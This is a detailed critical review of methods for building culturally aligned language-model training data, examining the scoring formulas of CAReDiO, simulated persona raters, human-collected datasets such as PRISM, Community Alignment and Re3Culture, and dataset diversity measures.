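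An answer's true probability in the culture is unknown, so Yao and colleagues substitute the probability the model assigns to that answer when told to respond as a member of the culture. The gap is then log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x), which equals Δ by Bayes' rule.

This makes Δ a graded version of CultureSPA's test. It measures how much more likely an answer becomes when the prompt names the country, whereas CultureSPA recorded only whether the answer changed. A larger gradient changes the model faster, but not necessarily for the better. If the model has a wrong idea of Nigerians, training on examples with a high Δ will reinforce that idea more quickly.

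The proof also treats an answer as a single token, the small unit of text that a model predicts at each step. The probability of any particular 150-word answer is close to zero, so 1 minus that probability is close to 1 for every answer and hardly distinguishes them.

### Testing the score on common and rare answers

Bayes' rule gives another way to calculate Δ, as the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the share of people in the target culture who would give the answer, divided by the average share across all cultures. The table applies this to four invented answers, with 15 equally likely cultures.

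| Answer | Share in target culture | Share in each other culture | Δ | Δ × share in target culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, and unique to the culture | 2% | 0% | 2.71 | 0.05 |
| Common, and unusual elsewhere | 60% | 5% | 1.93 | 1.16 |
| Very common, and fairly common elsewhere | 80% | 40% | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Nearly universal | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

The rare answer gets the highest score possible here, ln 15 (about 2.71), even if only one person in fifty holds that view. The nearly universal answer, such as a statement that family is very important, scores zero. Δ therefore measures identifiability, or how reliably an answer indicates where it comes from, which is much closer to distinctiveness than to representativeness.

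An answer could also get the maximum score by naming its country, whatever else it contained. The prompt for questions forbids naming the country, but the prompt for answers does not. Local details would have a similar effect. When a model trained on CAReDiO's data advised a South Korean who didn't get on with the boss, it suggested "ddeokbokki nights", after a Korean dish of spicy rice cakes. The phrase identifies Korea but tells the user little about what duties Koreans think a worker has to a boss.

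Yao and colleagues begin with mutual information, which averages over all possible answers and so gives common answers more weight. They then remove the averaging to score single answers, which also removes this extra weight. The last column of the table restores it by multiplying Δ by the share of the target culture that gives the answer. The answer that 60% give now ranks first, and the rare one's score falls almost to zero.

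One reasonable defense is that the proposition compares only answers that are about equally common, which excludes comparing an answer at 2% with one at 80%. Another is that the prompt for answers specifies widely accepted points, so eccentric views may seldom become candidates. But then the prompt has to ensure that the answers are common, because the formula assumes they are.

The prompt for raters also departs from the formula, because it leaves out how likely the answer would be in other countries. The simulated expert is given the question and the cultural points in an answer, and rates how representative each point is of the country's culture, from 1 ("not representative at all") to 5 ("very representative"). A statement that family matters greatly could therefore earn a 5, although it would score 0 by the formula.

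The rating also doesn't account for what the question alone reveals, which is the second term of Δ. This doesn't matter when a developer compares two answers to the same question, because the term is the same for both, but it does matter when the questions differ. For example, a question about hanging the character for good fortune at New Year already points to China, so even an excellent answer adds little under the formula, but a rater could still give that answer a 5.

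The prompt's question looks better than the formula's for a developer who wants beliefs that are central and widely held. But the proposition about gradients is about the formula, so it offers little support for examples that raters chose on a different basis.

### The distinctiveness score

For distinctiveness, Yao and colleagues start from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much several distributions differ. It is 0 if people in every culture give the same answers in the same proportions, and reaches its maximum if no answer occurs in more than one culture. If 80% of people in one culture and 40% in another answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and the two cultures have equal weight, the divergence is about 0.09, compared with a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69.

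In the generalised form of the measure, each culture has its own weight. The target culture gets a weight α, and the other 14 share the remaining 1 − α. The aim is to find answers for the target culture that make the divergence as large as possible, which takes three steps:

1. The divergence among all 15 cultures splits into two parts. One compares the target with the pooled answers of the others, and the other concerns only how those 14 differ among themselves. Nothing in the target's dataset affects the second part, so it drops out.
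2. The remaining part equals the mutual information between an answer and its source. Imagine that someone draws an answer from the target culture with probability α and from the pool otherwise, and a listener has to guess which. The less the two overlap, the more the answer reveals.
3. The exact amount depends on unknown probabilities, but a classifier that estimates the source provides a lower bound on it. An imperfect classifier can only underestimate how much the answers reveal on average.

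Applied to one answer at a time, the bound becomes the score

Γ = φ [log(φ / (1 − φ)) + log((1 − α) / 2α)] + log(1 − φ),

where φ is the classifier's probability that the answer comes from the target culture and not from any of the other 14.

The second proposition bounds the error of this approximation. It assumes that the classifier's error is always below some ε and that φ is always below some η, so the classifier is never too confident. Under these assumptions, choosing the answers with the highest Γ approximately maximises, answer by answer, a lower bound on the divergence, with an error of less than ε × |log(η(1 − α) / (2(1 − η)α))|.

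### Testing the score with two values of α

The formula for Γ becomes easier to read after some rearranging:

Γ = kφ − H(φ), with k = ln((1 − α) / 2α).

H(φ) is the binary entropy, −φ ln φ − (1 − φ) ln(1 − φ), which measures how unsure the classifier is. The entropy is 0 when φ is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.69 when φ is 0.5. If k is positive, answers that the classifier confidently assigns to the target culture get the highest scores, as they should. But k is positive only if α is below 1/3.

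Equal weights for all 15 cultures would make α 1/15 and k about 1.95. The error bounds that Yao and colleagues report for their classifier, however, match a value of 0.9, which makes k about −2.89. The choice reverses the ranking:

| Probability that the answer comes from the target culture (φ) | Γ with α = 1/15 | Γ with α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.13 | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | −2.14 |
| 0.9 | 1.43 | −2.93 |

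With α at 0.9, the printed formula gives an answer that almost certainly comes from the target culture a lower score than one that could equally well come from elsewhere, and it gives the highest scores to answers typical of other countries. A developer who followed it would select the least distinctive answers.

The derivation in the appendix contains an error, but it doesn't cause the reversed order. A factor of 2 starts outside the square bracket and appears inside it on the next line. Without that factor, the score would be φ ln(φ/α) + (1 − φ) ln((1 − φ)/(1 − α)), which measures how far the classifier's probability φ has moved from the prior probability α. When α is 0.9, the order is still reversed, because a φ of 0.9 equals α and scores 0, while a φ of 0.5 scores 0.51. When α is 1/15, the scores are 2.12 and 0.70, which is the right order.

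The definition of φ could explain the reversal. The main text defines φ as the probability that the answer does not come from any non-target culture, but a sentence in the appendix defines it as the probability that the answer does come from one. Under the appendix's definition, an answer that is 90% likely to be from the target culture has a φ of 0.1. With α at 0.9, it scores −0.61, the best value in that column, so the reversal would disappear. But when Yao and colleagues test the classifier, they treat a high φ as a good fit with the target culture, which conflicts with the appendix's definition.

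The formula for φ compares an answer's embedding with those of answers from different cultures. It resembles a softmax, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities that add up to 1. But a softmax takes the exponential of every score, and the printed formula has an exponential only in the numerator, so the results for the 15 cultures need not add up to 1.

If this is a typing error for an ordinary softmax, φ could never exceed 0.35. It would be that high only if the answer's embedding matched the target culture's perfectly and was the exact opposite of the other 14. Yet Yao and colleagues report maximum values of φ between 0.93 and 0.97. Their software may divide the similarities by a small number before taking exponentials, which is common practice and would allow such values.

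The method may still work. The software may use a different α or φ from the printed one, and Yao and colleagues report that the resulting data performs well. They have promised to release the code, which would show what they used, but their conference slides link only to a project homepage. Until the code is available, anyone rebuilding the method from the paper should use equal weights, define φ as the probability of the target culture, and check that distinctive answers score highest.

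Even in this corrected version, the two formulas measure the same property if the 15 cultures are equally likely and the classifier's probabilities are accurate. In that case φ equals p(c | x, y), so Δ equals ln(15φ) and both scores depend only on φ. They rank answers to the same question in the same order, except for answers with φ below 1/8, where Γ dips slightly. Anything representativeness adds in practice must then come from the rating prompt.

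### How accurate the classifier is

Yao and colleagues tested the classifier on 800 of their own synthetic question-and-answer pairs, 200 each for the United States, China, Japan and Poland. Three native speakers per country rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted their culture. The researchers converted these ratings, from lowest to highest, into probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.85 and 0.95.

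The embedding classifier was right for 91% to 95% of the pairs, depending on the country, and its probabilities differed from the speakers' by 0.10 to 0.18 on average. On the same pairs, GPT-5-Thinking was right for 91% to 97%, but its probabilities were further off for three of the four countries, and it was often overconfident. Yao and colleagues prefer the embedding classifier because Γ uses the probability, not just the verdict.

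The pairs may have been easy to classify because the model that wrote the answers had instructions to stress what is unique to the country, and an answer that names the country or a local dish makes the country obvious. The conversion from ratings is also rough. Under the rating guidelines, an answer that would be acceptable in any culture gets a 2, which converts to 0.3, even if everyone in the country agrees with it.

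For the embedding classifier, the error bounds from the second proposition were between 0.016 and 0.049. Yao and colleagues call these bounds very small compared with the largest possible divergence, which they put at 2.64. That maximum assumes cultures of about equal weight, whereas the bounds assume an α of 0.9. With α at 0.9 and the remaining weight shared equally, the divergence can't exceed about 0.59, so the bounds are 3% to 8% of that maximum. With equal weights, the maximum is 2.71, but the bounds grow to between 0.44 and 0.91, which is 16% to 33% of the maximum.

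The bounds are also not guaranteed to hold, because the proposition requires an upper limit on the classifier's error and the test gives only an average. The formula also evaluates the error only where the classifier is most confident, which happens to be where the error is small when α is 0.9. For an American answer with a φ of 0.5, the same reasoning allows an error of 0.49, thirty times the reported bound.

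Another experiment suggests that the details of φ may not matter much. Yao and colleagues built datasets for six countries with each kind of classifier, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B as the judge instead of GPT-5-Thinking. Models trained on the two versions had almost the same average benchmark scores (64.13 with embeddings and 64.05 with the judge). Yao and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of classifier. But the scores would also be similar if Γ had little influence on which examples the method keeps, which is possible because the prompts already ask for distinctive answers.

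### One model playing all the informants

The representativeness score depends on Yao and colleagues' explicit assumption that a large enough language model already has the competence that cultural consensus theory requires of an informant, and that the right prompts can bring it out. A single role may give an incomplete or biased picture, but using several roles should help correct this.

In a test of this, GPT-5 played seven roles for each country: three ordinary people, three experts and one cross-cultural researcher from abroad. The roles answered questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national survey items, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer in the country. A single role got 58.63% right on average, and the consensus of the seven got 59.92%.

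Scores rose in all seven listed countries, from 0.67 points for the United States to 2.92 for Poland. The listed scores average 59.77% and 61.52%, a gain of 1.75 points. These differ from the printed averages, which may include other countries. Yao and colleagues find especially large gains for countries that models know less about, and cite Russia and Poland. But Nigeria gained only 1.10 points, half as much as Germany.

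The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consensus either. The single-role scores are identical to those GPT-5 got elsewhere in the study with a generic instruction to act as a chatbot that knows the country well. Some of the gain could therefore come from the more detailed descriptions of the seven roles rather than from combining them.

Average agreement between the roles ranged from 0.79 for Mexico to 0.86 for the United States, which Yao and colleagues cite as evidence that the roles have different perspectives. For Nigeria, it was 0.80. If that figure is the share of questions on which two roles gave the same answer, cultural consensus theory would imply that each role is right about 89% of the time, and the majority of seven more than 99%. But the consensus was right for 60% of the questions about Nigeria.

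The theory fails here because the roles aren't independent. Two informants who are each right 60% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on at most 52% of the questions (0.6² + 0.4²). Agreement of 80% means they mostly make the same mistakes. Some of these mistakes are minor, because counting only the most common answer as correct is a strict standard when opinion is divided. But voting still can't remove an error that most of the voters make.

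Adding raters has the same limitation. Yao and colleagues found that training results improved as the number of raters grew. Averaging more ratings reduces random variation but does little to reduce a bias the raters share. If the errors of 21 raters had a correlation of 0.6, for example, their average would be no more accurate than that of 1.6 independent raters.

Such a panel can easily pass the standard check for a shared culture. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) had four personas of one model judge 310 moral dilemmas for each of 20 countries. With Qwen2.5-7B, the largest eigenvalue of the agreement matrix was typically 23 times the next, compared with the usual threshold of three. All 20 countries passed, and pairs of personas agreed on 95% of the dilemmas on average.

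The study takes this as a sign that the four personas share a coherent view and are not unrelated caricatures. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't show that people in the country hold that view, because a panel that repeated one stereotype would pass just as easily.

Researchers can also use the theory to detect this problem. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) proposes using it to tell whether models reflect real human diversity or "algorithmic homogenization", because it represents how much members of a group differ. For CAReDiO, that would mean comparing agreement among simulated raters with agreement among real people rating the same answers. If the simulated raters agreed far more than the people did, a developer would have reason to distrust their consensus.

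Yao and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They accept that nobody can yet simulate individuals precisely, but reply that CAReDiO needs only a varied group of agents competent enough to recognise what a culture shares. As evidence of this competence, they report that role-play raised the average benchmark score of Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B from about 58 to 69.

The evidence for competence is weaker than the 10.9-point total suggests. About 9.6 of those points came from Prism, a benchmark on which a language model rates free-form answers from 1 to 5. On the easier version of CulturalBench, a multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge, role-play slightly lowered the score. The reply also doesn't address the informants' lack of independence.

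Whether a model has the necessary knowledge probably depends on the country. Cohere's *The Culture Funnel* (2026) similarly notes that methods that adapt a model only when someone uses it assume the model already has enough cultural knowledge. But Cohere found that developers often lose cultural diversity when they assemble post-training data. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle with cultures that models know very little about, that focusing on representative beliefs may miss emerging practices, and that they worked only in English.

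One remedy they suggest is bringing human annotators into the method. Annotators would be best suited to the rating step, because the raters' question about representativeness works just as well with people. If 21 members of a culture each rated 1,000 finished answers, at a minute per answer and $12 an hour, the ratings would cost about $4,200 per culture, not counting recruitment. A developer could still use the model to write the candidates and have members of the culture decide which are representative.

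## Data collected from recruited members of a culture

A developer can pay members of a culture, such as Koreans, to answer questions instead of having a model imitate them. They can explain what they would do in a situation that no survey covers and give their own reasons. But the developer gets far fewer answers than a model would produce for the same money, and most come from people who are online, educated and comfortable with chatbots. The developer must also decide what to ask for.

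In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people to score models' answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did much the same on a larger scale to build the Community Alignment dataset. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built Re3Culture by asking people to rank values and write the answers themselves.

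| | PRISM | Community Alignment | Re3Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 1,500 | 3,603 | More than 700 |
| **Origin** | 75 countries of birth | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore |
| **Recruitment** | Prolific, a crowdwork platform | A data-labelling company | Local annotation companies |
| **Work per person** | 6 conversations (median) | 26 conversations (median) | At least 12 questions, or three hours |
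| **Main data** | 68,371 scored answers | 233,319 comparisons of answers | Ranked values and written answers for over 6,000 questions |
| **Viewpoint** | Personal | Personal | Personal and perceived-community |

### Scoring a model's answers

PRISM's participants first completed a survey about their background and their experience with language models. They described their values and wrote two to five sentences on how an AI system should behave. They then had conversations with models, often about values or controversial subjects. In the first turn of each conversation, they scored answers from several models, drawn from a pool of 21. The highest-scoring model then gave two answers at each later turn.

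Because every score is linked to a profile, a developer can study disagreement between individuals instead of averaging it away. The profiles are less useful for describing cultures. All participants spoke English, and Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that more than 40% came from the United States or the United Kingdom. At most 900 came from the other 73 countries, an average of about 12 per country. Only the British and American samples were matched to a census, by age, gender and ethnicity. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data to tailor models to individuals, describes these as the two countries where such matching was feasible.

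Even participants who perfectly represent their culture can only choose among the replies they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, a religious participant's choice may reflect only the replies' length or tone.

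### Varying the candidate answers

To see how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of their five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother, and chose one of four answers. For most prompts, two answers represented opposite ends of one of the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's map, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B.

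In every country, people's preferences spread across all four quarters of the map. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models with the same prompts in English. The models almost always landed in the secular, self-expression quarter, and their scores covered only 41% of people's scores. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average, 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording does not necessarily express different values.

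Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one model writes all the candidates together, with an instruction that they should "represent diverse values". Once the model has written a secular reply, another secular reply becomes less likely. This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, although the instruction did not mention tradition or survival. In Community Alignment, annotators chose among three such answers and a default one in the first turn, and among four varied answers in later turns.

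A training experiment supports using more varied candidate replies. Zhang and colleagues had a judge model always choose the more traditional reply to PRISM's prompts, then trained a small Llama model on those preferences with DPO. When trained on PRISM's original candidates, the model gave a more traditional reply than the untrained model in 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When trained on varied candidates, it did so in 81%. The same judge chose the training replies and scored the results, which is fair for comparing sets of candidates but doesn't show that traditional people would like the new replies.

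In the same survey, the two axes accounted for little of the variation between countries on these everyday prompts, despite wide variation within each country. Community Alignment may therefore reveal more about how Brazilians disagree with each other than about how they differ from Italians, which could make it less useful to anyone who wants distinctive examples.

Its topics add to this problem. Annotators first answered prompts from a shared list of 1,146, most of which a model had written under instructions to avoid politics, health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. They then wrote their own prompts, for which the guidelines suggested work, religion, family, politics or culture as topics. Questions about values are therefore more likely to be among the annotators' own prompts, where two people seldom answer the same question. The shared prompts are better for measuring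 disagreement, because 2,582 of them (counting translations separately) have at least ten annotators each.

Zhang and colleagues are unusually open about how hard it was to recruit a balanced sample. They aimed to match each country's users of generative AI rather than its whole population. In India, 69% of annotators were men and only 4% were over 55. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the company's auditors needed to read their explanations. The company paid between $28 and $90 an hour.

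After a second round of recruitment, Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education. About 74% of the Indian participants in the subset had completed post-secondary education, so a developer who used it to learn what Indians think about arranged marriage or caste would get mostly graduates' views.

### Why people preferred an answer

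Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues object that both datasets capture preferences between generic assistant replies, not the values behind those preferences. Yao, Hwang and colleagues tested this objection on PRISM conversations about values or controversial topics. They used a language model to sort the reasons participants gave in open-ended comments on the answers. A comment could contain several reasons.

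| Reason given for the preference | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the person's values | 11.4% |

Yao, Hwang and colleagues divided the pairs of answers into four equal groups by how far apart the answers' values were. From the most similar pairs to the most different, the share of comments that mentioned values was 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%. If values were driving the choices, people should mention them more often when the two answers express very different values, but the share fell after the second group.

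These shares probably underestimate the influence of values. A participant who dislikes a reply about divorce may call it unhelpful without realising that she disagrees with the view of marriage it expresses. PRISM's participants also usually commented on a whole conversation, not on each choice. Zhang and colleagues showed that the candidate replies expressed similar values, so people had few chances to choose on the basis of values. Community Alignment would allow a better test because it has more varied candidates and an explanation for 44% of its comparisons.

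A developer can't assume that a participant's preference for one answer over another reflects her values. A Japanese participant might choose an answer that recommends confronting her boss because it is well organised and the answer that recommends patience rambles. A model trained on her choice may then learn to recommend confrontation.

### Finding members and questions for Re3Culture

Yao, Hwang and colleagues wanted participants with long experience of the target culture. No single fact establishes this, since a Korean passport holder may have grown up in Canada, so they looked for consistent evidence from nationality, ethnicity, country and length of residence, main language, family background and sense of identity. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models.

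Prolific had only dozens of suitable people for China and Singapore and hundreds for Japan and South Korea, so the researchers hired local companies. They recruited over 150 people per culture, giving priority to groups that were still underrepresented by age or gender, by region in China, Japan and South Korea, or by ethnicity in Singapore. The companies charged from $15 an hour in China to $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including recruitment and quality checks. If 700 people each worked for three hours, the total would be about $48,000, or roughly $8 per question.

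The candidate questions came from chat logs, PRISM, CultureBank and several other collections, along with new ones generated by CAReDiO's method. After removing duplicates, Yao, Hwang and colleagues filtered them in four steps:

1. **Relevance to values.** GPT-5.2 kept questions that facts or rules alone can't settle and for which the user hasn't already chosen a course of action. In a test on 100 questions labelled by people, 86% of those it kept belonged there, and it found 78% of those it should have kept.
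2. **Plausibility.** GPT-5.2 searched the web for people in the target culture who had faced or discussed the situation. It scored each question from 1 to 5, and those with at least 3 went through.
3. **Distinctiveness.** Models from several developers answered in the role of the target culture, in the roles of six other cultures and with no role. A question passed if people could reasonably rank the values involved in different ways, and if the target culture's simulated answer differed enough from the others in its values and in its position or reasoning.
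4. **Importance in theory.** A model checked that the question turned on a conflict between values in established frameworks, such as Schwartz's or Hofstede's, and that a different ranking could change the decision.

Participants then browsed the remaining questions by topic. Before answering one, they rated how important its values were in their culture, how distinctive their culture's response would be and how plausible the situation was. They could answer it only if all three ratings were at least 4. Otherwise, they had to pick another question.

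Family, education, work and personal choices were among the most popular topics in all four cultures. Singaporeans chose religion and politics about two percentage points more often than the four-culture average, and Chinese participants chose family 1.3 points more often. These gaps are small, partly because each new question had to come from a different subtopic. The cultures differed more in which subtopics people chose, for instance within arts and traditions.

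### Ranking values before writing an answer

For each topic, participants wrote three to five principles about what people in their culture should or shouldn't do, and ranked them. For each question, they chose the relevant values from a list, added any that were missing and ranked them by importance. They then wrote an answer guided by that ranking and listed responses to avoid. Because most participants had no training in value theory, the listed values, such as protecting people's privacy or maintaining social harmony, are more concrete than Schwartz's.

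Yao, Hwang and colleagues collected the values separately because people can reach the same answer for different reasons. In one pair of answers, a Singaporean and a Chinese participant both want media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean mainly wants information to be accurate and verifiable, while the Chinese participant is more concerned about harm to society and public order.

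Two participants can give similar answers about misinformation even though one cares most about accuracy and the other about order. They might then disagree about whether a newspaper should publish an accurate report that could cause panic. A model that had learned only their shared answer would have no basis for telling them apart. A ranking of each participant's values would provide one, although neither participant answered the newspaper question. The researchers found such pairs by searching for answers with similar wording but different underlying values, so the pairs show that people can give similar answers for different reasons, but not how often they do.

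Yao, Hwang and colleagues also tested whether participants' value rankings matched their answers. A judging model rated 95.3% of answers as consistent with the participant's values, and could also confirm the order of those values in 34.9% of answers. When the researchers swapped the top two values without changing the answer, these figures fell to 84.5% and 12.5%.

The order therefore carries information, but in most cases the judge also accepted the wrong order. This supports asking participants for their ranking directly, since readers often can't recover it from the answer. The 95.3% partly reflects how the data was collected, because participants were told to follow their ranking and human reviewers sent back answers in which a lower-ranked value dominated.

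### Personal and perceived-community values

Each participant answered every question twice. For the perceived-community answer, they described what people in their culture broadly recognise or expect today, even if they disagreed with it. For the personal answer, they gave their own view. Take the question of what to tell a friend who wants to leave a stable job to become an artist. A Korean participant might report that most people around her would put security first, and then write that she would encourage the friend to go. (The question is one of the researchers' examples, but the answers are invented.)

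A developer needs to know whether a dataset contains people's own preferences or their perceptions of what their community values. Informants in a cultural consensus study should report the prevailing view, and CAReDiO asks its simulated raters for something similar. PRISM and Community Alignment collected personal preferences. Averaging these can reveal what most people privately want, but it can miss a shared expectation that many follow reluctantly. Yao, Hwang and colleagues warn that perceptions of the community favour highly visible norms, can repeat stereotypes and may lag behind changes in what people believe.

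The two sets of Schwartz scores from the same participants were similar but not identical. Quality control created some of the difference between the personal and community written answers. Reviewers checked any participant whose personal and community answers were highly similar in 60% to 80% of cases, and rejected the work if the share was above 80%. This rule catches people who copy their first answer into the second box, but it would also make someone who agrees with her neighbours on nearly everything revise honest answers. Reviewers also sent back community answers that they thought only a very small minority would give, so the community data partly reflects the reviewers' idea of the mainstream.

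The distinction between people's own values and those they perceive in their community helps explain what simulated members get wrong. Yao, Hwang and colleagues compared participants with models that played members of each culture, with and without demographic details. Role-play brought the models closer to the real distribution of values, but random subsets of participants were much closer. The simulated answers varied less between demographic groups than the real ones did. In nearly all the cultures, they were closer to the values participants perceived in their community than to participants' own values.

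Models tended to match people aged 18 to 44 better than older people. In Singapore, models matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. A simulation that fits younger adults best is a poor guide to what a whole culture recognises, though the models' closeness to perceived-community values may lend some support to CAReDiO, which aims for widely recognised beliefs.

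### How much groups within a culture differ

Yao, Hwang and colleagues measured how much Schwartz scores differed between groups. The average difference was 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between whole cultures. A developer who recruited only young people from Seoul could therefore misjudge Korean values almost as badly as one who surveyed another of the four countries instead.

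Small samples exaggerate the first figure. If 150 Chinese participants came equally from the five regions, each region would have 30. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, two groups of 30 from the same population would differ by about 0.19 on average by chance alone, compared with 0.08 for two groups of 175, about the size of a whole national sample. Chance can't explain the entire difference, because demographic groups were further from the full sample than random subsets were, but the real gap between groups is probably smaller than 0.306.

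Adding Nigeria or Sweden would probably have raised the average difference between cultures, because China, Japan and South Korea share a Confucian heritage and about three-quarters of Singaporeans are of Chinese descent. The result still agrees with Fischer and Schwartz, who found in much larger samples that most disagreement about values was between people in the same country.

### From questionnaires to situations

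Participants also completed the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Yao, Hwang and colleagues used to test whether abstract values predict what people prioritize in a particular situation. A model mapped the values participants ranked for each question to Schwartz's ten types. If a participant's answers put security above self-direction, but she ranked freedom of choice above financial stability when advising the would-be artist, the questionnaire's prediction was wrong for that pair.

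The questionnaires predicted the order correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Questionnaires from people with very different values predicted it less accurately, so a person's own profile contains some information about her choices.

The test was hard, though, because participants ranked only the values they considered relevant, which probably left out easy comparisons such as benevolence against power. Any mistakes in the translation to Schwartz's types would also push the result towards 50%. The figure applies to broad profiles, not to specific survey questions. The link was stronger in some of Dang and colleagues' scenarios, each of which matched a single survey question.

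Participants' priorities also changed with the topic. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity in questions about personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). Some of this is unsurprising, since questions about the law bring rules to mind. But a model that had learned only a culture's overall ranking would put these two values in the wrong order for one of the topics.

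### What the selection leaves out

Yao, Hwang and colleagues aimed to include enough people from different groups to study variation, and they don't claim that their participants match national populations. Participants had to know something about language models, which probably excluded many older and poorer people. The average for each culture also depends on which groups the companies could reach.

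The questions have a less visible bias, because models removed many of them before any participant saw them. The distinctiveness step keeps a question only if simulated Japanese people, for example, answer it differently from simulated members of other cultures. If real Japanese people hold an unusual view that the models don't reproduce, this step may remove the question. Participants could reject a question but couldn't restore one or write their own. The researchers' own results show that simulations understate variation and fit some groups poorly, which is a good reason not to use them to choose which questions participants see.

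The dataset also includes only questions that both the models and the participants identified as distinctive, which can exaggerate the differences between cultures. Suppose two cultures differ on 300 of 1,000 questions. If the selection keeps 80% of those and 10% of the other 700, the dataset will contain 240 questions on which they differ and 70 on which they agree. The cultures would then appear to differ on 77% of questions instead of 30%. This problem affects comparisons based on the written answers, but not the comparison of Schwartz scores, because everyone completed the same questionnaire.

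Participants' ratings of distinctiveness also depend on which cultures they have in mind, because the question on the form is only whether their culture would differ from "other cultures".

The distinctiveness step in Re3Culture draws on CAReDiO, an earlier project also led by Jing Yao and Xiaoyuan Yi. They have an interest in showing that their new dataset is needed, but their criticism of simulated members is more credible because it also applies to their own earlier method. They did not examine the requirement for distinctiveness in the same way. A developer who trains on Re3Culture would therefore need to add questions on which the four cultures agree, and could ask the same participants to answer them.

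## Measuring a finished dataset

A developer can test a dataset before training a model on it. Benchmark scores after training depend on the model and the training method as well as the examples, so checking the examples separately makes it easier to find the cause of a poor score.

Yao and colleagues ran several such checks on CARDSet, the dataset they built with CAReDiO, and on five others. They made one of the five, CultureData, by merging public hand-curated datasets.

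| Dataset | Average length | Cultural points | Points per 1,000 units of length | Similarity within a culture | Similarity between cultures | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureLLM | 48.6 | 245 | 5 | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.616 |
| CulturePark | 68.6 | 495 | 7 | 0.235 | 0.223 | 0.406 |
| CultureSPA | 46.7 | 518 | 11 | 0.261 | 0.264 | 0.410 |
| CultureBank | 87.4 | 442 | – | 0.229 | 0.187 | 0.167 |
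| CultureData | 16.8 | 1,521 | 91 | 0.199 | 0.127 | 0.330 |
| CARDSet | 200.4 | 2,027 | 10 | 0.251 | 0.202 | 0.324 |

The unit of length is probably words or tokens. The fourth column is calculated from the other figures, assuming 1,000 samples per culture. It leaves out CultureBank because its samples are not divided that way.

Among the six datasets, CARDSet has the second-highest similarity within a culture and only the third-lowest similarity between cultures. These figures don't match Yao and colleagues' conclusion that CARDSet has lower similarity than earlier datasets both within and between cultures, and therefore holds more diverse and unique knowledge.

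### Counting cultural points

The most direct measure of coverage is the number of separate claims about a culture that a dataset contains. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract these claims, which they call cultural points. For example, a dataset might contain three statements: young people should give up their seats to the old, old people shouldn't have to stand on a bus, and guests should take off their shoes. A sensible count would be two, because the first two express the same norm.

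CARDSet has a third more points than CultureData, but its samples are about twelve times as long, so CultureData has about nine times as many points for the same amount of text. CARDSet's lead could therefore come simply from giving GPT-4.1 more text to search. This doesn't make CultureData the better dataset, because a 17-word sample can describe a custom but has little room to explain the reason behind it.

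The count is also imprecise. CultureLLM is built on 50 opinions per culture, yet GPT-4.1 counted 245 points. It may have split single opinions into several points or counted rewordings as new ones. CARDSet's long answers contain more phrases to split, so the same problem could inflate its total even more.

A dataset that listed 2,000 dishes and festivals would match CARDSet's score without containing any beliefs about how people ought to live. A developer could guard against this by sampling the same amount of text from each dataset and counting only points about values.

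### Repetition in meaning and wording

Yao and colleagues measure redundancy as the mean embedding similarity between examples. The usual measure of embedding similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

Mean similarity can hide a lot of repetition. If four examples consist of two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs, two of the six possible comparisons score 1 and four score 0, so the mean is 0.33. Four different but slightly related examples would have the same mean if each comparison scored 0.33.

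The Vendi score distinguishes these cases. It starts from a matrix of the similarities between all examples, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides it by the number of examples. The eigenvalues of the result, written λ, add up to 1, and the score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

The score is the effective number of different examples. For the two identical pairs, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the score is 2. For the four slightly related examples, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the score is about 3.5.

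In a large dataset the gap is much wider. A mean similarity of 0.25, about the same as CARDSet's, could come from 1,000 examples that are all mildly related, with a Vendi score of about 310, or from four unrelated examples repeated 250 times each, with a score of 4. CAReDiO's similarity cut-off rules out such repetition in CARDSet, but the mean alone would not. Yao and colleagues don't report a Vendi score.

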